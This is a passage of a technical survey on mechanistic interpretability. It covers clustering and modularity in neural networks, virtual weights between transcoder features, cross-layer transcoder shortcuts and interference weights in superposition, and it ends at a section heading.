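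When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they reset each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed overall size after every training step. Otherwise, training could have lowered the n-cut just by rescaling neurons. Their main comparisons between trained and shuffled networks used the weights as trained, without this adjustment. Shuffling evens out differences in scale between neurons, so some of the gap between trained and shuffled networks could be due to scale.

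Renumbering the neurons in a layer also leaves the function unchanged. It doesn't affect the clusters, because the graph stays the same, but it can make a modular network look tangled in a diagram.

### Removing a cluster

The more direct test of a module is to disable it and see what the network can no longer do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) split each cluster by layer and compared the effect of disabling each piece with that of disabling each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

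First they measured how much accuracy fell when they disabled a group. They ranked each of the *n* clusters against its random groups, converted the rank to a percentile *p* (low if the cluster mattered more) and calculated

−(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*.

This statistic is about 0.98 if clusters are no different from random groups. For clusters based on VGG-16's weights, it was 2.54, so unusually many of them were very important. In ResNet18, however, disabling a cluster did slightly less damage on average than disabling random neurons.

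Next, Hod and colleagues checked whether the damage fell on particular classes of image, as it would if one cluster handled dogs and another handled vehicles. In almost every condition, it was no more concentrated than for random groups. In a third test, they generated an image to activate a whole group as strongly as possible, and clusters generally responded more strongly than random groups. The neurons in a cluster therefore seem to respond to related features of the input, but these tests can't show what function, if any, the cluster has. Clusters based on weights did about as well as those based on correlated activations.

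Experiments with built-in modules help explain why the link between modular structure and function is weak. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) used a simple network with adjustable separation between modules. The modules performed separate functions only when the separation was extreme. A survey, *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), describes the same pattern in a design with two parallel modules, which became functionally entangled with even a moderate number of connections between them. If this carries over to larger networks, clusters that send 70% of their connection strength elsewhere are unlikely to work independently.

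Tests on groups of neurons could also miss modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) proposes looking for modules among subspaces, which are sets of directions in activation space. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one task uses the direction (1, 1) while another uses (1, −1). Each neuron takes part in both tasks, so disabling either one damages both. Removing the direction (1, 1) damages only the first task. The network is modular, but its modules don't align with individual neurons. The paper again tests modules by ablation, measuring both the damage to the intended task and the collateral damage to others.

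### Features that are active together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for modules among SAE features instead of neurons. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, they counted the blocks in which both were active (*n*<sub>11</sub>), only the first (*n*<sub>10</sub>), only the second (*n*<sub>01</sub>) or neither (*n*<sub>00</sub>). They tried several measures of association, and the most successful was the phi coefficient,

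*φ* = (*n*<sub>11</sub>*n*<sub>00</sub> − *n*<sub>10</sub>*n*<sub>01</sub>) / √(*r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>0</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>0</sub>),

where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of blocks with and without the first feature, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>0</sub> are the same for the second. If each feature is active in 10 blocks out of 100 and they share 8, *φ* is (8 × 88 − 2 × 2)/900, or 0.78. If they share only the one block expected by chance, it is 0.

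Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering to these associations. With two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. They call these clusters lobes, by analogy with the brain.

The clustering used no information about the features' directions, so the researchers could test whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They clustered the features again, this time by cosine similarity, and the two sets of clusters agreed more than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it performed better than a version trained on random directions, by 74 standard deviations.

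With thousands of features, even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from chance, so these figures are a poor measure of how sharply the lobes divide. Random directions are also a weak baseline. Nava and Wyart's work on word vectors suggests that co-occurrence in text alone can give related concepts similar directions. "Functional" here means only that the features are active in the same stretches of text. The lobe tests involved no ablation, so they don't show that a lobe's features work together.

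Li and colleagues also examined structure at a smaller and a larger scale. At the small scale, they looked for parallelograms, in which, for example, the offset from "man" to "woman" equals the offset from "king" to "queen". Their first search among SAE features found mostly noise, so they turned to the model's activations on pairs of words with known relations. One cause of the noise was word length. If one coordinate represents "capital city" and another the number of letters, the offset from Austria to Vienna is (1, −1) and the offset from Switzerland to Bern is (1, −7). Removing the second coordinate makes the two offsets match. Linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate labelled groups, made the parallelograms much clearer. Some improvement was guaranteed, since the method uses the known relations to choose those directions.

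At the large scale, Li and colleagues measured the shape of the whole cloud of feature directions. The variance along the *n*th-widest axis fell roughly as a power of *n*, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 near the start and end of the model, whereas a round cloud would have about the same variance along every axis. The 100th axis therefore has about 11% of the first axis's variance at layer 12 and about 32% in the outer layers. They suggest that the middle layers compress information, but say they haven't explained why the structure forms. They also report that features cluster most in the middle layers, although their plot of "clustering entropy" seems to show the opposite under their own definition.

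In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups of co-active features affect the model's output. They linked SAE features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of one prompt. Dropping features active on more than 1% of ordinary text left small connected groups, including one for China and one for capital cities.

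Researchers tested the groups by asking the model for China's capital while disabling the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group. They counted the test as a success if the model answered "Abuja". They also swapped groups for relations, such as "capital city" and "language", and swapped country and relation groups at the same time.

| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
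|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Deng and colleagues selected some of the groups by their effects in earlier ablations, but they used differently worded prompts for the final test. The success on countries is therefore good evidence that these groups carry the information their labels describe. The verb results are much weaker, and attempts to switch the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. These groups are also far smaller than a lobe, so they don't show how the whole model divides.

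### Communities of attention heads

Most of the work on larger modules in language models has concerned attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, clustered them using only the weights. Two heads can be many layers apart, so Wang scored how well the directions one head writes to the residual stream match those that a later head reads:

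*C* = |*RW*| / (|*R*| |*W*|).

*W* is the matrix the earlier head writes with, *R* is one of the matrices the later head reads with, and |·| is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change *C*, so this score avoids the rescaling problem.

Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512 possible connections between attention heads in GPT-2 small, comparing each connection's strength with others of the same type and distance. The Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with more internal connections than expected by chance, then found five communities among the model's 144 heads, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads, which copy repeated patterns.

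To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the second half only by copying, so the drop in its error from the first half to the second measures how well it copies. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads in the community at their average values removed 94.7% of the drop, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

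The random sets are a weak control, because ablating any 30 heads that included all five induction heads would probably do a lot of damage. The increase from 60.8% to 94.7% is more informative, because it suggests that the clustering found supporting heads that tests of individual heads had missed. A better control would combine the five induction heads with 25 random ones. Wang repeated the ablation in six models but tested only this ability, so the functions of the other four communities are unknown.

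Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads by activity instead. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded whether each head focused unusually strongly on some token, then clustered heads that tended to do so on the same texts. Xu then disabled a cluster and compared the damage with that from disabling five random sets of heads.

The clusters passed this test in two 1-billion-parameter models, on both artificial and natural text. In one case, disabling five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B raised the model's error on an artificial copying task by 1.85, slightly more than disabling all 16 heads in that layer. But even with every head active, the model's top prediction was right only 1% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about how it copies. Xu also used existing labels for the heads when choosing which cluster to test.

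OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many interchangeable MLP blocks, called experts. When Xu separated the texts by which experts they used, the clusters matched the known types of head better than chance, by about three standard deviations. But disabling the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions. Heads can be active together because they respond to the same input, even if they contribute little to the output or add something that later layers cancel.

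An attempt to match modules to broad human skills had even less success. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) used pruning to link parts of three Llama-based models to datasets, and linked the datasets to skills such as memory and language. The Louvain algorithm grouped the parts into communities with distinct mixtures of skills, but groups of related skills did not match the standard cognitive categories. Fine-tuning a skill's community changed the weights more than fine-tuning a random set of parts of the same size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best.

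### Training networks to be more modular

Reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties, so ordinary training does little to place related neurons near each other. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, therefore gave every neuron a position in space, penalised long connections more than short ones, and swapped neurons during training when this shortened the connections. The method produced small networks whose modules were visible in a diagram.

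Filan and colleagues had instead changed the initial weights. They randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, then strengthened the weights within groups and weakened those between them. On digits, the n-cut after training and pruning was 5.75, compared with 8.88 without this change, and accuracy did not fall. The method was much less effective in convolutional networks. Since the groups were random, these clusters probably reflect the initial weights more than any natural division of the task.

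Mixture-of-experts language models are already divided into parts, called experts, which often specialise in surface patterns such as particular tokens. *EMO* (2026) describes a model whose training required all tokens in a document to share one pool of experts. Groups of experts came to specialise in subject areas, even though the documents had no subject labels. The full model performed as well as standard mixture-of-experts models, and a small subset of its experts remained effective when used alone. This is stronger evidence of separate function than a cluster in a graph, because the subset works without the other experts.

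Making groups of neurons more distinct doesn't necessarily make the individual neurons easier to interpret. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained vision transformers with a penalty that encourages nearby neurons to behave alike. The circuits responsible for the models' outputs became more concentrated in local clusters, but individual neurons were no more likely to have a single meaning. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the usual neuron-level measures can miss improvements in interpretability.

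## Calculating connections between features from the weights

A trained network stores weights only between neurons, so researchers have to calculate the strength of connections between features that are spread over several neurons or are many layers apart. They can do this in a transformer because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so each layer's contribution is a separate term in the sum.

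### From one feature's output to another's input

A transcoder feature has two vectors. Its input vector *e* sets the direction in the residual stream that activates it. Its output vector *d* is what it adds to the stream per unit of activation. Before the activation function, the total for a target feature *t* is

*h*<sub>*t*</sub> = *e*<sub>*t*</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *x* is the stream and *b*<sub>*t*</sub> a constant. The stream is the sum of everything that earlier layers have written. If a source feature *s* is active with strength *a*<sub>*s*</sub>, one term of that sum is *a*<sub>*s*</sub>*d*<sub>*s*</sub>, so the source contributes *a*<sub>*s*</sub>(*d*<sub>*s*</sub> · *e*<sub>*t*</sub>) to the target's total. The part in brackets is the virtual weight:

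*V*<sub>*st*</sub> = *d*<sub>*s*</sub> · *e*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Neither vector changes after training, so the virtual weight is the same for every prompt.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions. A surname feature writes (2, 1), and a later citation feature reads with (3, −1). The virtual weight is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. On a token where the surname feature has an activation of 0.5, it adds (1, 0.5) to the stream and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the citation feature's total. If everything else has written (1, 4), that contributes 3 − 4 = −1, and the total is 1.5. Taking the dot product with the whole stream, (2, 4.5), also gives 6 − 4.5 = 1.5.

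The effect of a virtual weight also depends on the target's other inputs. The target activates only if its total input passes a threshold, so 2.5 may have no effect when other features push the total down. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, by a factor that varies with the prompt. On a given token, this factor doesn't change the relative sizes of the contributions to a feature, because it scales them all equally.

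### What attention adds

So far the source and the target are on the same token. Attention heads also carry information from one token to another. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the usual way to analyse a head, which splits it into two parts. A fixed matrix, here called *O*, transforms whatever the head moves. The other part calculates the attention pattern, which sets how much each token takes from each earlier one. If a head moves the source's output from token *p* to token *q*, the contribution to the target on *q* is

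*a*<sub>*s*</sub> × *α*(*p* → *q*) × (*e*<sub>*t*</sub> · *Od*<sub>*s*</sub>),

where *α* is the attention that *q* pays to *p*. If *O* swaps the two coordinates in the example, (2, 1) becomes (1, 2), and the weight through this head is 3 − 2 = 1.

That weight is fixed too, but *α* depends on the prompt. There are also many routes, because at each layer a signal can stay in the stream or pass through any of the heads. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so two features separated by four attention layers have 13<sup>4</sup>, or 28,561, routes between them, each with its own fixed weight and product of attention values.

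Most methods, including the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, take *α* as given and don't explain it. The graph for the multiple-choice question therefore could not show how Claude 3.5 Haiku picked out 1945.

A head's attention score depends on pairs of features, one on each token, so explaining it requires a weight for every pair, or a million weights per head for a thousand features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added these explanations to graphs for single prompts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few interpretable subspaces in which features on the two tokens must align. Neither paper maps attention for all inputs.

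### How transcoders separate weights from activations

As with InceptionV1's expanded weights, a simple product can mislead if there is a nonlinearity between the two features, and with SAEs there is often an MLP block between them. For example, if the block has one neuron that computes ReLU(*z* − 1), raising *z* from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds 1. No single number describes the connection through this neuron, and averaging over many prompts would hide what happens on any one of them.

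*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem by replacing the block with a transcoder. The nonlinearity is then inside each feature, and everything between one feature's output and the next one's input is linear. The first feature's contribution to the second therefore factors into its activation, which depends on the model's input, and a virtual weight, which does not. In the paper's tests on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse and accurate as SAEs, and people found the features about equally interpretable.

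The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying a feature's input vector by each token's vector shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were endings such as "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

To test how much this could reveal, Dunefsky and colleagues picked features at random and tried to work out what they did without seeing any text that activated them. For a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they knew only the position of a strongly activating token in a hidden passage. They traced which earlier features contributed there and read those features' meanings from the weights. These suggested that the token was a semicolon, preceded by an opening bracket, a surname and a year from around 1970. They guessed that the feature detects semicolons inside academic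 citations, and the texts that activated it confirmed this. The guess relied on activations from the hidden passage as well as the weights.

They also calculated fixed weights through an attention head that they already knew mattered for one task. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and this head, in layer 9, passes the first year to features in layer 10. The early features with the strongest connections through the head included ones for two-digit numbers, although such numbers make up only about 100 of the model's 50,000 tokens.

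### Graphs for one prompt and weights for all of them

Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to cross-layer transcoders, whose features have a separate output vector for each layer they write to. The virtual weight adds up those that reach the stream before the target reads it:

*V*<sub>*st*</sub> = (Σ<sub>*ℓ*</sub> *d*<sub>*s*</sub><sup>*ℓ*</sup>) · *e*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *ℓ* runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. If the surname feature also writes (1, 0) to the next layer, its weight to a citation feature after both layers is (3, 1) · (3, −1) = 8.

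Their attribution graphs use these weights on one prompt at a time:

1. They run the model and record its attention patterns and rescaling factors, which they then hold fixed.
2. They replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features, and add whatever the transcoder got wrong as constant "error nodes".
3. They calculate the strength of every link between active features, including the routes through attention.
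4. They prune the graph, which by default removes about nine nodes in ten and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

The error nodes guarantee that the result gives the same output as the model, so matching outputs are not evidence that the graph is right. Without this correction, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the model in half of the non-trivial cases tested.

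One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying the right letter in the right place, and these promote "DAG". The word features and the letter features are on different tokens, so attention carries every link between them. Ameisen and colleagues' global analysis would show none of these links, because it uses only the direct route through the residual stream.

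### Weighting connections by how often features meet

Virtual weights also suffer from interference, since features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest weights to a feature for "say a game name" came from features with no clear connection to games.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how the two features behave on real text. Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's contribution over all tokens, counting only those where the target is active:

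ERA<sub>*st*</sub> = E[**1**(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> > 0) *a*<sub>*s*</sub>] × *V*<sub>*st*</sub>.

E is the average and **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

TWERA<sub>*st*</sub> = (E[*a*<sub>*t*</sub>*a*<sub>*s*</sub>] / E[*a*<sub>*t*</sub>]) × *V*<sub>*st*</sub>.

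This invented example has four tokens, on which the target's activations are 0, 0, 1 and 3.

| Source | Activations on the four tokens | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related feature | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Unrelated feature | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature that is always active | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Feature that suppresses the target | 6, 6, 0, 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

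Both scores remove the unrelated feature, as intended. On the real feature, sorting by TWERA kept two sensible connections from the original list, including one from a feature for ultimate frisbee, and filtered out many unrelated ones.

The last two rows show two problems with these scores. An always-active feature with a tiny weight scores nearly as high as the related one, and Ameisen and colleagues did find extremely small weights with strong TWERA values. The suppressing feature scores zero because it keeps the target off, so these scores would miss much of the inhibition that a global method should reveal. They also depend on the sample of text, and avoiding that dependence is part of the reason for reading weights.

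The other remedy is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through Claude 3.5 Haiku and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the unadjusted virtual weights between these features made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers feed into features such as "6 + 9", which work like entries in a lookup table and feed into features for properties of the answer.

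A short argument shows why the middle step has to exist. A feature's total is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so for any feature

*h*(1 + 4) + *h*(2 + 3) = *h*(1 + 3) + *h*(2 + 4).

If the feature is active on both sums that equal 5, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so with a threshold of zero the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers.

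Interventions on the sum 36 + 59 agreed with this map. Reversing the activations of the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit features but had little effect on those for the answer's rough size, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. But arithmetic is an unusually favourable case, because researchers can try every input and see exactly when each feature is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features when they looked only at ordinary text.

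### Reading a feature's meaning from its connections

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, wanted to avoid TWERA's dependence on a dataset. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it stands far above the rest, and then tests what it suggests:

1. It compares a feature's input vector with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the outliers.
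2. It finds earlier features with unusually strong virtual weights to this one, and adds the tokens that describe them.
3. It runs the model on each of these tokens alone and keeps those that activate the feature.

For a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to "all", the first step gave the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But a feature in layer 18, whose own tokens are "all", "All" and "ALL", has a very strong virtual weight to the layer 20 feature. The same connection appeared in an attribution graph for "The team completed all".

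The third step can also discard words that correctly describe a feature. One layer 3 feature responds to Python code for drawing graphs, and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". Those words don't activate it without the surrounding code, so they failed the test. The word "receptor" activates it on its own and passed, so the description left out the plotting half of the feature's behaviour. The test is still needed because strong connections can come from unrelated features. For example, a feature for plant-dwelling insects had one of its strongest connections from a feature for FAQ pages.

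WeightLens found a tested description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the older method, a language model writes descriptions from strongly activating texts. On about 250 features per layer in Gemma, WeightLens descriptions generally did at least as well as these when tested on whether new text based on the description activated the feature. They did worse when tested on whether the feature was active *only* on what the description covers, as the plotting case suggests. Middle layers in Gemma and Llama had the fewest readable features. The features that WeightLens could not describe also had poor descriptions from the older method, so part of the difficulty lies in the features themselves.

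### Training transcoders to have few connections

Instead of filtering a dense set of connections, one can train the dictionary to have few of them. In a sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder, training learns a mask alongside the features, which either allows a connection between two features or sets its virtual weight to zero. The choice holds for all inputs. A suppressing connection can survive, because the mask doesn't depend on the two features being active together. (A more radical approach trains the language model itself with few nonzero weights.)

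The only results so far are early ones from Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew. At a typical level of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked interpretable, though that is still a lot of connections to read. Many features died during training, and errors built up from layer to layer even when every connection was allowed.

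Feature splitting makes the weights harder to interpret because it adds connections between features. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection from each. If the dictionary also had a general animal feature, the later feature might need only one connection. This makes hierarchical dictionaries useful for interpreting weights.

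### Checking image models for shortcuts

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* trained cross-layer transcoders on three vision transformers: CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINO, trained on images alone; and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. It measured the strength of the link between two concepts by multiplying the virtual weight between them by the share of data on which both are active.

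For each of 50 ImageNet classes, the researchers tested the links by replacing the activations of ten upstream concepts with their averages and measuring accuracy.

| Model | Unchanged | Ten random concepts | Top ten by virtual weight | Top ten by co-activation | Top ten by both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
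| ImageNet classifier | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined score found more important concepts than either part alone in all three models. This is the study's best evidence that the weights add information that co-activation doesn't capture. But the graph is less independent of the input than the researchers' term "input-invariant" suggests, because half of the score comes from data.

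They then used the graph to look for shortcuts, which are features that a classifier relies on even though they aren't part of the object. Their rule selects concepts with a strong link to the class but low co-activation with it in a mixed collection of photographs. In the ImageNet classifier, it found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had found by other means.

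These matches are encouraging, but interference weights can also appear as strong weights between concepts that seldom occur together. A harmful shortcut and a connection that the model never uses cannot be distinguished by the rule alone. Distinguishing them requires an intervention, such as removing the graffiti concept and checking whether freight cars become harder to recognise, and a count of how many candidates fail that test.

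The study did intervene on a known shortcut, using graphs built from particular images instead of the global one. A CLIP-based classifier tends to mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds. The researchers compared graphs for images with land and water backgrounds, and ablated the concepts found in only one of them. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for the best earlier method, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The comparison requires knowing in advance that the background is the problem, and the results don't cover either kind of bird on water.

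### Intermediate steps that cross-layer transcoders can skip

A virtual weight describes the transcoder. It also describes the model only if the model computes in the same way, which is less certain when a feature can write to many layers.

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, in which a feature writes only to its own layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph, which is much easier to read. But the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, and the cross-layer graph did not. If the model does this, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches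 the answer.

A toy network makes the objection clearer because its true computation is known. Researchers set its weights by hand to calculate (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder's weights therefore show no connection from the XORs to the answer, even though cutting that connection in the original network destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps.

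The training objective favours this shortcut because Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty depends on the length of all a feature's output vectors concatenated into a single vector. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, using it to produce the outputs of later features therefore adds less to the penalty than activating those features separately.

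There are signs of the same effect in language models. Cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 small had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had nearly even numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of why the model writes "sell" in the MIT software licence's list of permitted actions. The cross-layer graph looked like plain memorisation. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

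The toy result proves that a perfect reconstruction can hide a step, but it is harder to show that this happens in real models. A lookup table can easily cover 16 inputs but may not be able to cover the variety of ordinary text. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, and one cross-layer dictionary may have missed a feature that another would find. The verb features change what the model writes on unrelated text, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of the per-layer transcoder, but this doesn't show how much the memorised answer depends on them.

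Going back to per-layer transcoders wouldn't guarantee faithful connections either. Ameisen and colleagues made small changes to the activations in the 18-layer model and in its transcoder-based replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosines. Penalising each output vector separately would remove the reduced penalty for writing to many layers, but an informal trial on Qwen 3 found little change in how active features were spread across layers. Limiting each feature to writing to the next few layers would at least rule out direct connections between the most distant layers.

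Ameisen and colleagues mainly reply that researchers should test the connections they care about in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Their method nearly guarantees the effect on a direct target, so the effects further along are the informative part of such a test. Ablating a single feature can also be too weak to detect anything. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing one cross-layer feature at a time had no effect for most features. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B made any difference.

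Some transcoder features can be checked against the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined a prompt that a model completes with "red" and rebuilt the output vectors of two per-layer features from four neurons each. For features like these, a virtual weight is close to a short sum of connections that exist in the original network. No comparable check covers cross-layer features that stand in for several layers at once. The hardest test for those features is input unlike the training data, where a lookup table and a two-step calculation are most likely to give different answers.

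## Interference weights: connections that do no useful work

Even a transcoder that matched a model perfectly would have interference weights, because its features would still outnumber the dimensions they share. Some of these unwanted connections are useless to the model, and others make its predictions worse.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network has to copy three features from its input to its output, but everything has to pass through a layer with two dimensions. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

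*d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *d*<sub>2</sub> = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*<sub>3</sub> = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network writes and reads each feature along the same direction, so the virtual weight between two features is the dot product of their directions. For features 1 and 2 it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other pairs give the same result:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
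| From 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Copying requires only the weights of 1, so the six weights of −0.5 are interference weights. No arrangement of three directions in a plane makes all six zero, because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other.

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative totals into zero, and the copy is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. This does little harm if the two features seldom occur together. Even a researcher who knew all three features perfectly would see six inhibitory connections in the table, and might mistake them for a mechanism that makes the features compete.

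In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Olah pointed out that the weights between two crowded layers have to share space too, and called this weight superposition. Let *x*<sub>*i*</sub> be the direction of input feature *i* and *y*<sub>*j*</sub> the direction of output feature *j*. An ideal connection from *i* to *j* then leaks into the connection from *k* to *l* in proportion to

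(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x*<sub>*k*</sub>) × (*y*<sub>*j*</sub> · *y*<sub>*l*</sub>).

Suppose both layers use the triangle and the network needs just one connection, of strength 1, from input 1 to output 1. It also gets eight others. The four that share an endpoint with the wanted connection have strength −0.5, and the remaining four have strength (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25.

Overlap sometimes strengthens a useful connection. If the network also needs connections from input 2 to output 2 and from input 3 to output 3, each adds 0.25 to the first connection, which rises to 1.5. Olah noted that weights seem able to reinforce each other like this, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) later found that interference can help when features tend to occur together. For example, when an autoencoder compresses data about words, "December"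 can contribute to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

### Two ways to define interference

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues compared two definitions. One starts from ideal weights. Imagine expanding the network so that every pair of features has a weight of its own, and then training the expanded network directly. The weights it learns are the ideal ones, and interference is whatever separates them from the weights we observe:

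observed weight = ideal weight + interference.

In the triangle, each −0.5 has an ideal weight of 0, so all of it is interference.

Under the ablation definition, researchers set one virtual weight to zero and measure the change in the loss. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

The definitions can classify the same weight differently. If the ideal weight is 1 and compression has shrunk it to 0.6, the ideal-weight definition counts −0.4 as interference, while the ablation definition counts the whole weight as real because the network needs it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another case, in a toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values. In that network, a feature can excite an unrelated output while another neuron inhibits the same output to cancel the error. The ablation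 definition counts the inhibition as real because removing it would worsen the network's performance, but a network with enough room would have no error to cancel.

Both definitions require too much computation to apply to a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ideal weights also depend on a hypothetical training run, in which the expanded network might learn connections that the original never represented, or use the extra capacity to create new superposition.

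Calculating the ideal weights from the observed ones may not work either. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, so they can share it. If ideal weights added up under compression, the weight would instead be 2 + 2 = 4. Olah and colleagues suspect that such sharing rules out compressed sensing, a standard mathematical method for recovering sparse data, because the method assumes that compression is linear.

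### A network that copies 100 features

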